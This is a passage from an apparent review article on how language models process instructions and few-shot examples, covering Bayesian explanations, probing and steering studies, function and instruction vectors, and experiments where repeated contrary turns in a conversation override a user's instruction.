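Llama-2-7B did much worse with 32 edited examples than with none, even though the examples were correct. Neutral statements did less harm, so the edited examples can't just have obscured the task. The more likely reason is that they fit two rules, as Paris and Tokyo do. One rule is to judge the whole sentence, and the other is to give the opposite of what words like "wonderful" suggest. Ordinary examples rule out the second rule, and when half the examples were ordinary, Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0%. When only a quarter were ordinary, it scored 80.3%, although eight clear counterexamples should be enough for an ideal Bayesian to reject the second rule.

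Ordinary examples can mislead too. When the test reviews were also edited, Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% with no examples, 48.0% with ordinary examples and 88.7% with edited ones. The model may have learned from the ordinary examples that words of praise make a review positive, which is wrong for a sentence with "can't" in it. Examples that resemble the test items don't always help, though. Gemma-4-2B's accuracy on the edited reviews fell from 46.1% with ordinary examples to 28.8% with edited ones.

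The effect was smaller in logic puzzles. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the eight worked examples and shuffled the premises without changing the answers. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its score without examples. In complex arithmetic problems, irrelevant numbers in the examples lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 50.5% to 28.2%, but the two larger Llama-2 models did not get worse.

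Larger models seem largely protected from the harm that correct examples can do. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B never lost more than 1.3 points on reviews or logic puzzles when edited examples replaced all the ordinary ones, even with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off. The harm is therefore mainly a concern for people who use small models.

### Examples that help a model use what it already has

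Examples can also help by getting a model to use information it has already extracted from the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) studies this with a puzzle about fruit. The researchers place a different fruit on each square of a hidden grid, walk around it at random and list the 48 to 80 fruits they pass. They then give several pairs, such as "lime → cucumber", that illustrate a move of two squares in a fixed direction. The model has to make the same move from another fruit, but the prompt never mentions a grid.

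Earlier research found that models fail at this task even when their internal activity reflects the layout of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 solved puzzles before the question, each with the fruits in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, with reasoning switched off, exceeded 80% when given 32.

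To find out why, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, to tell which fruits were neighbours on the grid. For Qwen3-4B-Base and a grid of 16 squares, the probes scored about 0.78 without solved puzzles and 0.76 with 16 of them (guessing would score 0.5), so the solved puzzles hadn't given the model a better map of the grid.

Next, the researchers removed the map from the model's activity and compared the damage with that from removing an unrelated component of the same size. Removing the map did more damage, relative to removing the unrelated component, when the prompt contained 16 solved puzzles than when it contained none. This held for all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five grids, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The examples seem to have made the models rely more on a map that they had built even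 without examples.

Models could also narrow down the answer by elimination. On a grid of 16 squares, the pairs and the question use 13 fruits, and the answer is always one of the other three. Solved puzzles also show this pattern. When the researchers shuffled the list of fruits in the question, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, but GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement but not all of it, because models that had narrowed the choice to three fruits still picked the right one more than a third of the time.

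Random answers in the solved puzzles lowered accuracy substantially, unlike in Min and colleagues' tasks. A model can't learn from pretraining which fruit lies two squares from a lime, so it has no default answer. Yet solved puzzles from grids of a different shape also helped, which suggests that the models learned a method and not just a layout.

### Features that the writer did not intend

The Bayesian formula also predicts that models will copy accidental features of the examples. Suppose a company gives a model three sample replies to customers, and all happen to begin with "Thank you for your message". The samples fit the task "reply politely", but they also fit the narrower task "reply politely and begin with this phrase". If one polite reply in ten begins that way, each sample is ten times as probable under the narrower task, so three samples multiply the odds in its favor by 1,000.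 Even if those odds were 1 to 100 before the samples, they would be 10 to 1 afterward. The same reasoning applies if every sample is about 40 words long.

That calculation is only an illustration, but experiments show that models pick up incidental features. Min and colleagues found that random answers did even less harm when each answer appeared as often as it does in the real data, so models seem to learn how common each answer is. The negations in Qiu and colleagues' film reviews are another such feature.

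The order of examples also affects a model's output. It wouldn't affect an ideal Bayesian, which multiplies the likelihoods of the examples and gets the same product in any order. Qiu and colleagues used prompts with 32 examples, 24 of them edited reviews, and varied where the edited reviews appeared. Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% when they were scattered at random, 77.6% when they came last and 74.8% when they were in the middle. The researchers suggest that small models give the most weight to the latest examples. But Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited reviews came first (83.4%) and best when they came last (97.1%), so there is no general rule about which position counts most. Order made little difference to the models with 70 billion weights.

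A user who wants the model to copy only the link should therefore vary everything else in the examples, such as the length, opening words and order of the answers. It also helps to include a case like Canberra, which fits the intended task but not the obvious alternative.

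## What happens inside a model given an instruction or examples?

A model may answer "Katze" when told "Translate cat into German" and also when shown three English words with their German translations, followed by "cat". It may not reach the answer in the same way both times, so researchers have examined the numbers that models compute along the way. They disagree about whether a model has one general mechanism for following instructions and whether instructions and examples work through the same parts of the network.

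Language models process text in layers, typically a few dozen. At every token, the model holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, its internal activity at that token, and each layer adds its results to these numbers. Every layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. After the last layer, the model turns the activity at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

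A probe can show that this activity contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activity and check whether the output changes. They either copy in activity from another prompt or add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector or direction.

### Looking for a general signal of compliance

If a single mechanism handled instruction-following, its activity should differ between success and failure for every kind of instruction. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) combined 100 requests, such as writing a resume or a joke about programmers, with five types of instruction that a program can check: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, repeat a word, add placeholders in square brackets, and end with a given sentence. Four chat models with up to 13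 billion weights wrote responses. The researchers then trained probes on each model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the response began, to predict whether the model would comply.

The table shows the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how well a probe would do if it recognised only the type of instruction, based on the success rates that Heo and colleagues report for each type.

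| Model | New requests, familiar instruction types | New instruction types | Recognising the type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes did well on new requests but performed close to chance on new types of instruction. Training on 23 types instead of five didn't help, and Heo and colleagues conclude that the models probably have no single direction for compliance that applies across instruction types.

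Even the probes' good scores may have little to do with compliance. Llama-2-7B-chat used a requested word often enough 86% of the time but avoided forbidden words only 19% of the time, so the type of instruction alone predicts success fairly well. The researchers divided the data by request, which seems to mean that each probe trained on all five types. In that case, a probe that recognised only the type would have scored slightly higher than the actual probes did. This would also explain why the probes failed on types they had not seen.

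Heo and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the models' activity just before the response. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while adding random directions lowered it slightly. The direction therefore has a small influence on what a model does.

### A direction for each instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, got larger effects by computing a separate vector for each instruction. For example, they gave a model the request "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without an instruction to format the output as JSON, a structured data format. They subtracted the activity at the last token of one prompt from that of the other and averaged over many requests:

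v = average of (activity with the instruction − activity without it)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to Messi and leaves what the instruction adds. They then scaled v to length 1, which gives u, and added it at one layer while the model answered a new request:

new activity = old activity + c × u

The number c sets the strength. For format instructions, they chose c so that the activity along u reached its usual level for prompts that contain the instruction.

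Across four models with up to 9 billion weights, adding the vector raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt didn't contain the instruction. (Some responses comply by chance without the vector, for instance by containing no commas.) When the prompt did contain the instruction, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and the vector noticeably helped two of the four models. With a vector for brevity, one model's answer to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as c rose from 0 to 40.

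The method worked poorly for the instruction to end with a particular sentence, probably because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and was lost in the average. The vector for "don't use this word" made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted the vector for including the word. That fits the evidence that mentioning a forbidden word can prime a model to use it, although adding a vector isn't the same as giving the instruction in words.

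These results show that a model's activity contains usable information about particular instructions. Each vector makes the model do one specific thing, so the results don't show a general mechanism for following instructions.

### One probe for nine tasks

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It uses nine tasks, including writing a sentence of a given length, avoiding a word, producing JSON and writing a positive review. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained specialist probes for each task to tell responses that satisfied the instruction from responses that didn't, and general probes on all nine tasks together. The table shows the average accuracy over all probes, layers and positions in the text. This average includes positions where the activity contains no useful information, so the best probes did much better.

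| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for character count | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Specialist for topic | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| Average of the nine specialists | 75% | 76% | 71% |
| General probe | 68% | 72% | 63% |

The general probe did worse than eight of the nine specialist probes for Gemma, seven for Llama and six for Qwen. If each model used a single mechanism across tasks, the general probe should have done about as well as the specialists. It trailed their average by only 4 to 8 points, though, so the results are compatible with some sharing between tasks. Some specialists also worked on related tasks. Llama's topic probe, for example, was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and word exclusion.

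Rocchetti and Ferrara then tested whether the tasks depend on the same information. To remove what a model's activity contains about, say, sentiment, they trained a simple classifier to judge success at the sentiment task, deleted the direction it used, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 55% of the time. Then they ran the probe for another task, such as topic, on the reduced activity and calculated

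normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

If the topic probe's accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, the drop would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, or half of its advantage over guessing. Most removals had little effect on other tasks, and the exceptions were often one-way. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes.

Rocchetti and Ferrara describe this test as causal, but it measures the accuracy of a probe, not the model's output. They didn't check whether the model broke more instructions after the deletion. A probe could rely on information that the model never uses to write an answer.

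Rocchetti and Ferrara also used a fixed set of responses, collected from four language models and existing datasets, and fed them to each tested model as if they were its own answers. To create failures, they paired prompts with correct answers to a different version of the task, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words. The probes therefore measured whether a model's activity reflects how well a given text fits a prompt. That may involve different processes from writing a text that fits.

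This matters most for Rocchetti and Ferrara's claim that models monitor constraints as they write and don't plan for them. They base it on probes that were at chance before the response and became accurate once it had begun. But before the response, the model has processed only the prompt, so its activity is the same whether the experimenter supplies a good or a bad response next. No probe could have beaten chance at that point, so the result isn't evidence against planning. Heo and colleagues used responses that the models wrote themselves, so their probes could have detected a plan. But if those probes mainly detected the type of instruction, they aren't good evidence for planning either.

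The three studies largely agree on the main question. Rocchetti and Ferrara present Heo and colleagues' work as evidence for a dedicated compliance dimension, but that dimension didn't carry over to new types of instruction either. Small models seem to have several partly overlapping mechanisms for satisfying constraints, and nobody has found a single mechanism that works for all constraints.

### From the instruction to the answer

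A model without a general compliance signal could still have a general way of reading an instruction and preparing for the task. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for one in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Some tasks came in pairs that took the same inputs, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the full stop that ends the instruction, before the adjective appears. They then gave the model only a meaningless filler token and the adjective, and replaced the filler's activity with the recorded activity. The correct answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

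The model had therefore condensed the instruction into a reusable form before it had any input to apply it to. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this form an instruction vector. It worked best when they copied the activity of several layers at once. For the question of whether an animal can fly, copying layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than either layer alone would suggest. In general, they found that

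effect of two layers together ≥ effect of one + effect of the other

An experimenter who tests one component at a time can therefore miss components that matter only in combination.

The researchers also rephrased each instruction about 200 times, and a probe identified the task from the instruction vector more than 98% of the time. Most rephrasings of "state its antonym" probably still contain "antonym" or "opposite", so the probe may have relied on keywords. But changing the rest of the wording didn't obscure the task.

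Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced which attention heads carry information from the end of the instruction to the answer. In the earliest layers, nearly the same heads were active whatever the instruction. In later layers, the active heads depended on the task. They conclude that early layers build the instruction vector in a standard way and that the vector then selects the later processing. Base models also formed these vectors, but the researchers say the vectors can select the right processing only after instruction tuning. This would fit the evidence that tuning largely helps a model use links it already has. They traced only the models with 1 billion weights.

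Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, ask which weights tuning changed to produce the ability. A component can look important because it collects the results of other components, even if tuning didn't change it much. They therefore copy the weights of a single attention head or neuron from a tuned model into its base model, run the same prompt, and measure how far this moves the base model's activity towards an instruction direction. They compute this direction much as Stolfo and colleagues do.

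share restored = (similarity after copying − similarity of base model) / (similarity of tuned model − similarity of base model)

Similarity here means how closely the activity points in the instruction direction. A share of 1 would mean that copying one component's weights removed the whole difference between the two models.

Sun and colleagues describe three stages. Components in early layers supply features of the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers combine and pass them on, and later components turn the result into output. This order is partly a matter of definition, because they classify components as suppliers or executors according to whether they come before or after the layer where they measure the direction. Still, like Bigoulaeva and colleagues, they describe a route that different instructions share, followed by task-specific processing. Such a route would be compatible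 with Rocchetti and Ferrara's results, since they probed for a signal that an instruction has been satisfied, not for the path by which it takes effect.

### How to extract a function vector

Most research on how models process examples uses function vectors, a method from Todd and colleagues. A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task when a researcher adds it to the model's activity. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to extract one from examples:

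1. Collect prompts with solved examples of a task, such as translation into German, that the model completes correctly. Record the output of every attention head at the final token, and average each head's output over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "Brot". The prompt no longer shows which word translates which.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, and repeat for every head.
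4. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks. Add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The measurement in step 3 is called the causal indirect effect. For a head h, it is

effect(h) = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output of h replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "Katze" is 5% after a shuffled prompt and 12% once the researcher has replaced the head's output, the effect is 0.07. Step 4 then gives

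function vector for task t = Σ average output of h on task t

where the sum runs over the 20 chosen heads.

Davidson and colleagues add a function vector about a third of the way through the layers, while the model reads a prompt that doesn't identify the task. If a function vector for translating into German works, the model answers "Katze" after "cat" and "Hund" after "dog", even though the vector doesn't contain those words.

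### Separate heads for instructions and examples?

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions. A large Llama model wrote instructions for 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that doesn't describe the task, using random tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts that contained only an input raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

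They then compared the 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions with the 20 for examples. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after tuning. Two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average, so four is well above chance, but most heads on each list are not on the other.

In most models, adding both vectors at once worked better than adding either one, which suggests that they contain different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, so part of the benefit came just from adding a larger vector. Individual heads had smaller effects for instructions than for examples. Models may spread the information from an instruction over more heads, and if some of these heads work only together, testing one head at a time would miss them.

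Vectors from instructions generally worked better in tuned models than in base models, while vectors from examples worked well in both. In the OLMo-2 family, instruction vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on human preferences, but the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. Instruction vectors from some tuned models also worked when added to the corresponding base models.

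Davidson and colleagues infer that learning from examples is more basic to language models than following instructions. They also built mixed vectors from the heads identified with one type of prompt and those heads' activity on the other. Consistent with this inference, the heads identified with instructions were usually more useful for examples than the heads identified with examples were for instructions. This evidence from inside the network gives some support to the preference for examples, but mainly for base models, which few people use directly.

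Instructions and examples also seem to take effect at different points in the text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found usable information at the end of the instruction. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied prompts with solved examples in Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion weights. They copied the activity from a single token into a prompt without examples. This got the model to do the task when the activity came from the colon just before an answer, but mostly failed for other tokens. Yet a probe could identify the task throughout the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish information that is present from information in a form that can drive an answer. This distinction is a reason to be cautious about claims that rest on probes alone.

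On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the copied activity restored more accuracy when it came from a prompt with more examples. The other two tasks were counting colours and counting fruit in short lists. The models got better at these with more examples, but even after 32 examples the copied activity restored less than half of the models' accuracy. Learning from examples must involve more than a single vector, at least for counting tasks.

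### Heads whose output describes the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap between instructions and examples. They translated each attention head's output into words, using the same calculation that turns a model's final activity into scores for the next token. Some heads gave words that describe the task. For antonyms, the highest-scoring words included "opposite" and "reverse"; for capitals, "cities"; and for plurals, "multiple" and "dozen".

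The researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each of 17 tasks. A head qualified for a prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens was on the task's list, and it qualified for a style of prompt (instructions or examples) if it did so on at least 10% of those prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of the heads that qualified for a task were the same for instructions and examples. This comparison covered only prompts that the model answered correctly.

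These heads serve more than one task. One gave "cities" when the model had to name a capital and "companies" when it had to name the maker of a product. It gave the same kind of word for both styles of prompt, although "The capital city of Japan is" shares almost no wording with "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads affect the answer. They gave the model a prompt with only an input, such as "Japan:", and replaced the heads' outputs with averages from prompts that included either instructions or examples. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both cases. Averages from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, didn't have this effect. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

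A second group of heads produces the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When the researchers strengthened the heads that describe the task, more heads in the second group gave the right answer. The first group seems to specify what kind of fact the second group should retrieve.

### Why the two results are compatible

Yang and colleagues found 73% overlap in the same tuned Llama model in which Davidson and colleagues found four common heads out of 20. The results are compatible because the researchers chose heads by different criteria, and a head can easily meet one and not the other. Davidson and colleagues looked for heads that make the correct answer more probable, whatever their output looks like, whereas Yang and colleagues looked for heads whose output translates into words for the task, however small each head's effect.

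The cut-offs differ too. Davidson and colleagues used one list of 20 heads for all tasks. Yang and colleagues made a separate list for each task and included heads on fairly weak evidence, one matching word on one prompt in ten. This low cut-off makes overlap easier to find, but it can't explain the whole result, because unrelated tasks had far fewer heads in common under the same rule.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives further evidence that the criterion matters. The researchers extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors were nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions. They then selected heads that represent a concept consistently across formats, and these were mostly different from the heads behind the function vectors. Function vectors steered a model best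 when the format stayed the same, while vectors from the consistent heads carried over better to other formats and languages.

Instructions and examples probably work partly through the same attention heads, which represent what the task is, and partly through different ones. The different heads may depend more on how the prompt presents the task. That would explain why a method that selects heads by their effect on answers in one format finds so little overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for examples.

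### Why wording changes the result

The heads that describe the task may also explain why wording affects accuracy. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at finding antonyms of the same words varied by a factor of four across prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. On this account, unfortunate wording makes the signal for the task too weak to override other associations, rather than making the model misunderstand the task. For example, when asked who produces the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes named the film instead of the manufacturer, Dodge.

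To test this, the researchers took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced the heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the errors but not all, so a weak signal is one of several causes of failure.

Extra examples seem to help partly by strengthening the signal from these heads. As the researchers added examples, accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. Yang and colleagues suggest that these heads may be one way a network carries out the Bayesian updating that some theories of in-context learning describe.

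Examples can also strengthen the wrong task. Yang and colleagues give the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second pair could show either a product's maker or its country of origin. The model answered with a country, "America". Prompts with such an ambiguous pair activated the heads for producers less, and the heads for countries more, than prompts with clear examples did.

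Heo and colleagues offer another explanation of wording effects, but their evidence is weaker. They changed 20 prompts that banned certain keywords by rephrasing them, simplifying the instruction or choosing a more familiar task. In two Llama-2 models, rephrasing shifted the activity along their compliance direction more than the other changes did. They conclude that phrasing is crucial to whether a model complies. But in this comparison they didn't measure whether the rephrased prompts led to more or less compliance, and the direction may mostly reflect the type of instruction.

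### What the mechanisms imply for pattern matching

These findings count against the strict surface version of the pattern-matching claim, which holds that models react only to familiar wording. If that were true, a written instruction and a list of country-capital pairs should not activate the same heads with the same effect. But wording and format do influence how strongly a model represents a task inside the network, and function vectors from two question formats can be almost unrelated even when the concept is the same. This evidence fits well with a weaker surface version, in which a model represents the task but the form of the prompt affects how reliably it carries the task out. The findings don't bear on the statistical version of the claim, which is true of any trained model.

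The evidence best supports the view that instructions and examples select abilities the model already has. A function vector makes a model translate or name capitals even though it contains no answer, so the rest of the network must already be able to do the task. The instruction vectors described by Bigoulaeva and colleagues seem to select later processing in much the same way. A model that selects an existing ability can still be following an instruction, just as a bilingual person does when asked to translate.

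Models may also combine familiar steps rather than select a single ready-made task. Yang and colleagues tested questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They found separate attention heads for "country" and "capital", and activating both sets restored between 12% and 50% of the model's performance. However, the combinations they tested were simple.

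The design of the experiments favoured the selection version to some extent, because researchers can only extract a vector using prompts that the model already answers correctly. They therefore chose familiar tasks and often dropped those on which a model failed. Most tasks also had one-word answers, and most of the detailed results come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Yang and colleagues studied 13 models with up to 70 billion weights and also tried a longer task. By strengthening the heads for "Python", they got a model to switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but when they strengthened the heads too much, the model only repeated the word "Python". Switching languages is also much simpler than following 30 rules throughout a coding job.

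A better test of the selection version would use an instruction that matches no familiar task, such as the rules for the changed operators in Thimmaiah and colleagues' programming language. If a model built a usable vector from those rules alone, it would be hard to argue that the instruction had only selected something the model had already learned.

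## What happens when the instruction says one thing and the context shows another?

In most prompts, the instruction and the rest of the context call for the same behaviour. When they conflict, the model's answer shows which had more influence. Next-token prediction favours the context, while instruction tuning favours the instruction. Researchers have tested this conflict with repeated letters and, more recently, with conversations in which the assistant seems to have ignored the user for up to 50 turns.

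### A repeated pattern with an unexpected ending

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest in 2022 for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. One winning task, by Tomasz Korbak, asked models to break a pattern. A typical prompt asks for six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", and supplies the first five: A, B, A, B, A. The model chooses A or B for the last. B would continue the alternation, so the right answer is A. In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organisers' announcement, Korbak explains that completing patterns helps a model predict text, so large models probably become very good at it. To follow the instruction, they have to suppress that habit.

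McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report results on 1,428 such items in *Inverse Scaling*. Guessing would give 50%, but nearly all the larger models scored zero, which means they always favored continuing the pattern. The smallest model in most families got some items right, possibly because it was worse at detecting the alternation. The only larger models to score above zero were two versions of GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3 with further training on highly rated outputs.

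Most of the other models were base models, so it isn't surprising that they continued the text instead of following the instruction in it. McKenzie and colleagues also concede that "unexpectedly" is vague. But human checkers gave the intended answer on every item they saw, so the vagueness can't explain scores of zero.

### Up to 50 turns of the wrong answer

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested the same conflict in chat models. A user gives an instruction for the whole conversation and asks a series of questions. The researchers write the assistant's first answers, each of which breaks the instruction in the same way. The model then answers one more question on its own.

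In a short trial with two of these contrary turns, the user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question in the conversation, and then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*. The inserted answer is "EU". Without commenting, the user asks for the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the inserted answer is "EU" again. Finally, the user asks for the capital of Ireland. A model that answers "USA" has followed the instruction, and one that answers "EU" has continued the pattern.

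Five of the instructions required a fixed answer like this one. The other four fixed answers were "I love being helpful", "I hate being helpful", "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", each with its opposite as the inserted answer. Eight more instructions required a different answer each time. In one, the user asks for every question to be translated into Russian, but the inserted answers translate it into French. Others required code in JavaScript rather than Python, or a casual style with emoji rather than an academic one. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 contrary turns, with 35 trials for each length and instruction.

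The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and the number of contrary turns at which its compliance first fell to 50% or less.

| Model | Fixed answers: average | Fixed answers: turns to 50% | Tasks: average | Tasks: turns to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
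| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| All 13 models | 27% | | 43% | |

These figures come from the paper's first version, published in May 2026, which the researchers have since revised. That version gives two averages for GPT-5.2 with fixed answers, 10% in the main results and 17% in a comparison with its reasoning mode. Developers have released newer models since then, so the table doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would do.

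With fixed answers, the models' averages range from 1% to 99%, and nine of the 13 had fallen to 50% or less by the third contrary turn. The two Llama models raise the overall average to 27%; the other eleven average 15%. With tasks, the averages range from 4% to 70%, and only three models had fallen to 50% by the third turn.

Neither size nor general ability explains the differences. Qwen3 235B did worse than the much smaller Gemma-3 12B with fixed answers and about as well with tasks. Compliance with fixed answers had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, or on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Compliance with tasks had a moderate correlation with IFBench scores (0.55), just short of statistical significance. Only strong correlations can be detected with 13 models, though.

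Training after the base model makes a difference. Camassa and Shiller compared three stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. After instruction tuning alone, it followed the fixed-answer instructions 43% of the time when there was one contrary turn. After further training to prefer the better of two responses, it followed them 85% of the time. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, brought no further improvement. At every stage, however, compliance with these instructions had dropped to zero by 16 contrary turns.

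### An odds calculation

The Bayesian formula for examples in a prompt can also describe this conflict. Suppose that the instruction sets the odds that the model will comply, and that each contrary turn multiplies these odds by the same factor f:

odds after n contrary turns = starting odds × fⁿ

A factor of 0.2 would mean that an inserted answer is five times as probable if the conversation follows the pattern as it is if the conversation follows the instruction. With starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the instruction, two different factors give:

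| Contrary turns | Odds of compliance if f = 0.2 | Odds of compliance if f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 19.8 to 1 | 89.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 to 1 | 80.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | 72.2 to 1 |
| 43 | almost zero | 1.07 to 1 |
| 44 | almost zero | 0.96 to 1 |

Continuing the pattern becomes more probable than complying at turn 3 if the factor is 0.2, and at turn 44 if it is 0.9. Two models with the same strong initial tendency to follow the instruction can therefore switch at very different points. A stronger instruction may delay the switch by only a few turns. If the starting odds were 9,999 to 1 and the factor 0.2, the switch would come at turn 6 instead of turn 3.

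The averages in the results depend on which conversation lengths Camassa and Shiller chose, and half of these had eight contrary turns or fewer. The researchers always took the model's most probable token, so a model with these odds would comply in every trial before the switch and in none after it. One that switched at turn 3 would comply at two of the 12 lengths and average 17%, and one that switched at turn 44 would comply at 11 and average 92%.

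All of this is an illustration, not a fit to the data. Nobody has measured these factors in the 13 models, and the factor probably doesn't stay constant, because the twentieth "EU" in a row adds little information to the first nineteen.

### Instructions that agree with trained values

Compliance also depended on which answer the instruction asked for. Averaged over all models and lengths, models complied 32% of the time when told to answer "I love being helpful" and 18% of the time when told to answer "I hate being helpful". They complied 33% of the time with "The earth is round" and 23% with "The earth is flat".

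Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest difference. It followed fixed-answer instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its trained values or the facts, and 6% of the time when they contradicted them. Given its overall average of 49%, these figures imply that it followed the neutral instruction to answer "USA" about 60% of the time. So the content of the instruction seems to have both raised and lowered compliance relative to the neutral case.

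The design makes this difference larger. When the model is told to say "I hate being helpful", the inserted answers all say "I love being helpful", so its default and the pattern both oppose the instruction. When it is told to say "I love being helpful", its default supports the instruction and only the pattern opposes it. This is consistent with evidence that models break more of the rules that oppose their defaults. In the odds calculation, the default would change the starting odds.

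Few of the other models showed such a large gap. It was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, and the average across the 12 models other than Opus was only about 6. Some models had almost no room for a gap because they hardly ever complied with any fixed-answer instruction. When tasks asked models to work a liking or disliking of helpfulness into their answers, the direction of the effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 complied 48 points more often when the instruction agreed with its trained values, Kimi K2 complied 51 points less often, and Opus showed almost no difference.

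### Why tasks hold up better than fixed answers

Eleven of the 13 models followed instructions more often with tasks than with fixed answers. This could be because a task requires the model to use the question, for instance by translating it, or because the model's answers vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two possible causes by running two further conditions on three models.

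In one condition, the user asks the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", but the inserted answers always say "economics". The model has to read the question, but its answer is a single word. In the other condition, the user asks for one to three sentences about a random animal whatever the question is, but the inserted answers are about geography. Here the model can ignore the question, though the answers vary. A second version of this condition swaps the two topics.

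| Instruction | Uses the question | Answers vary | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | No | No | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | Yes | Hardly | 20% | 17% | 93% |
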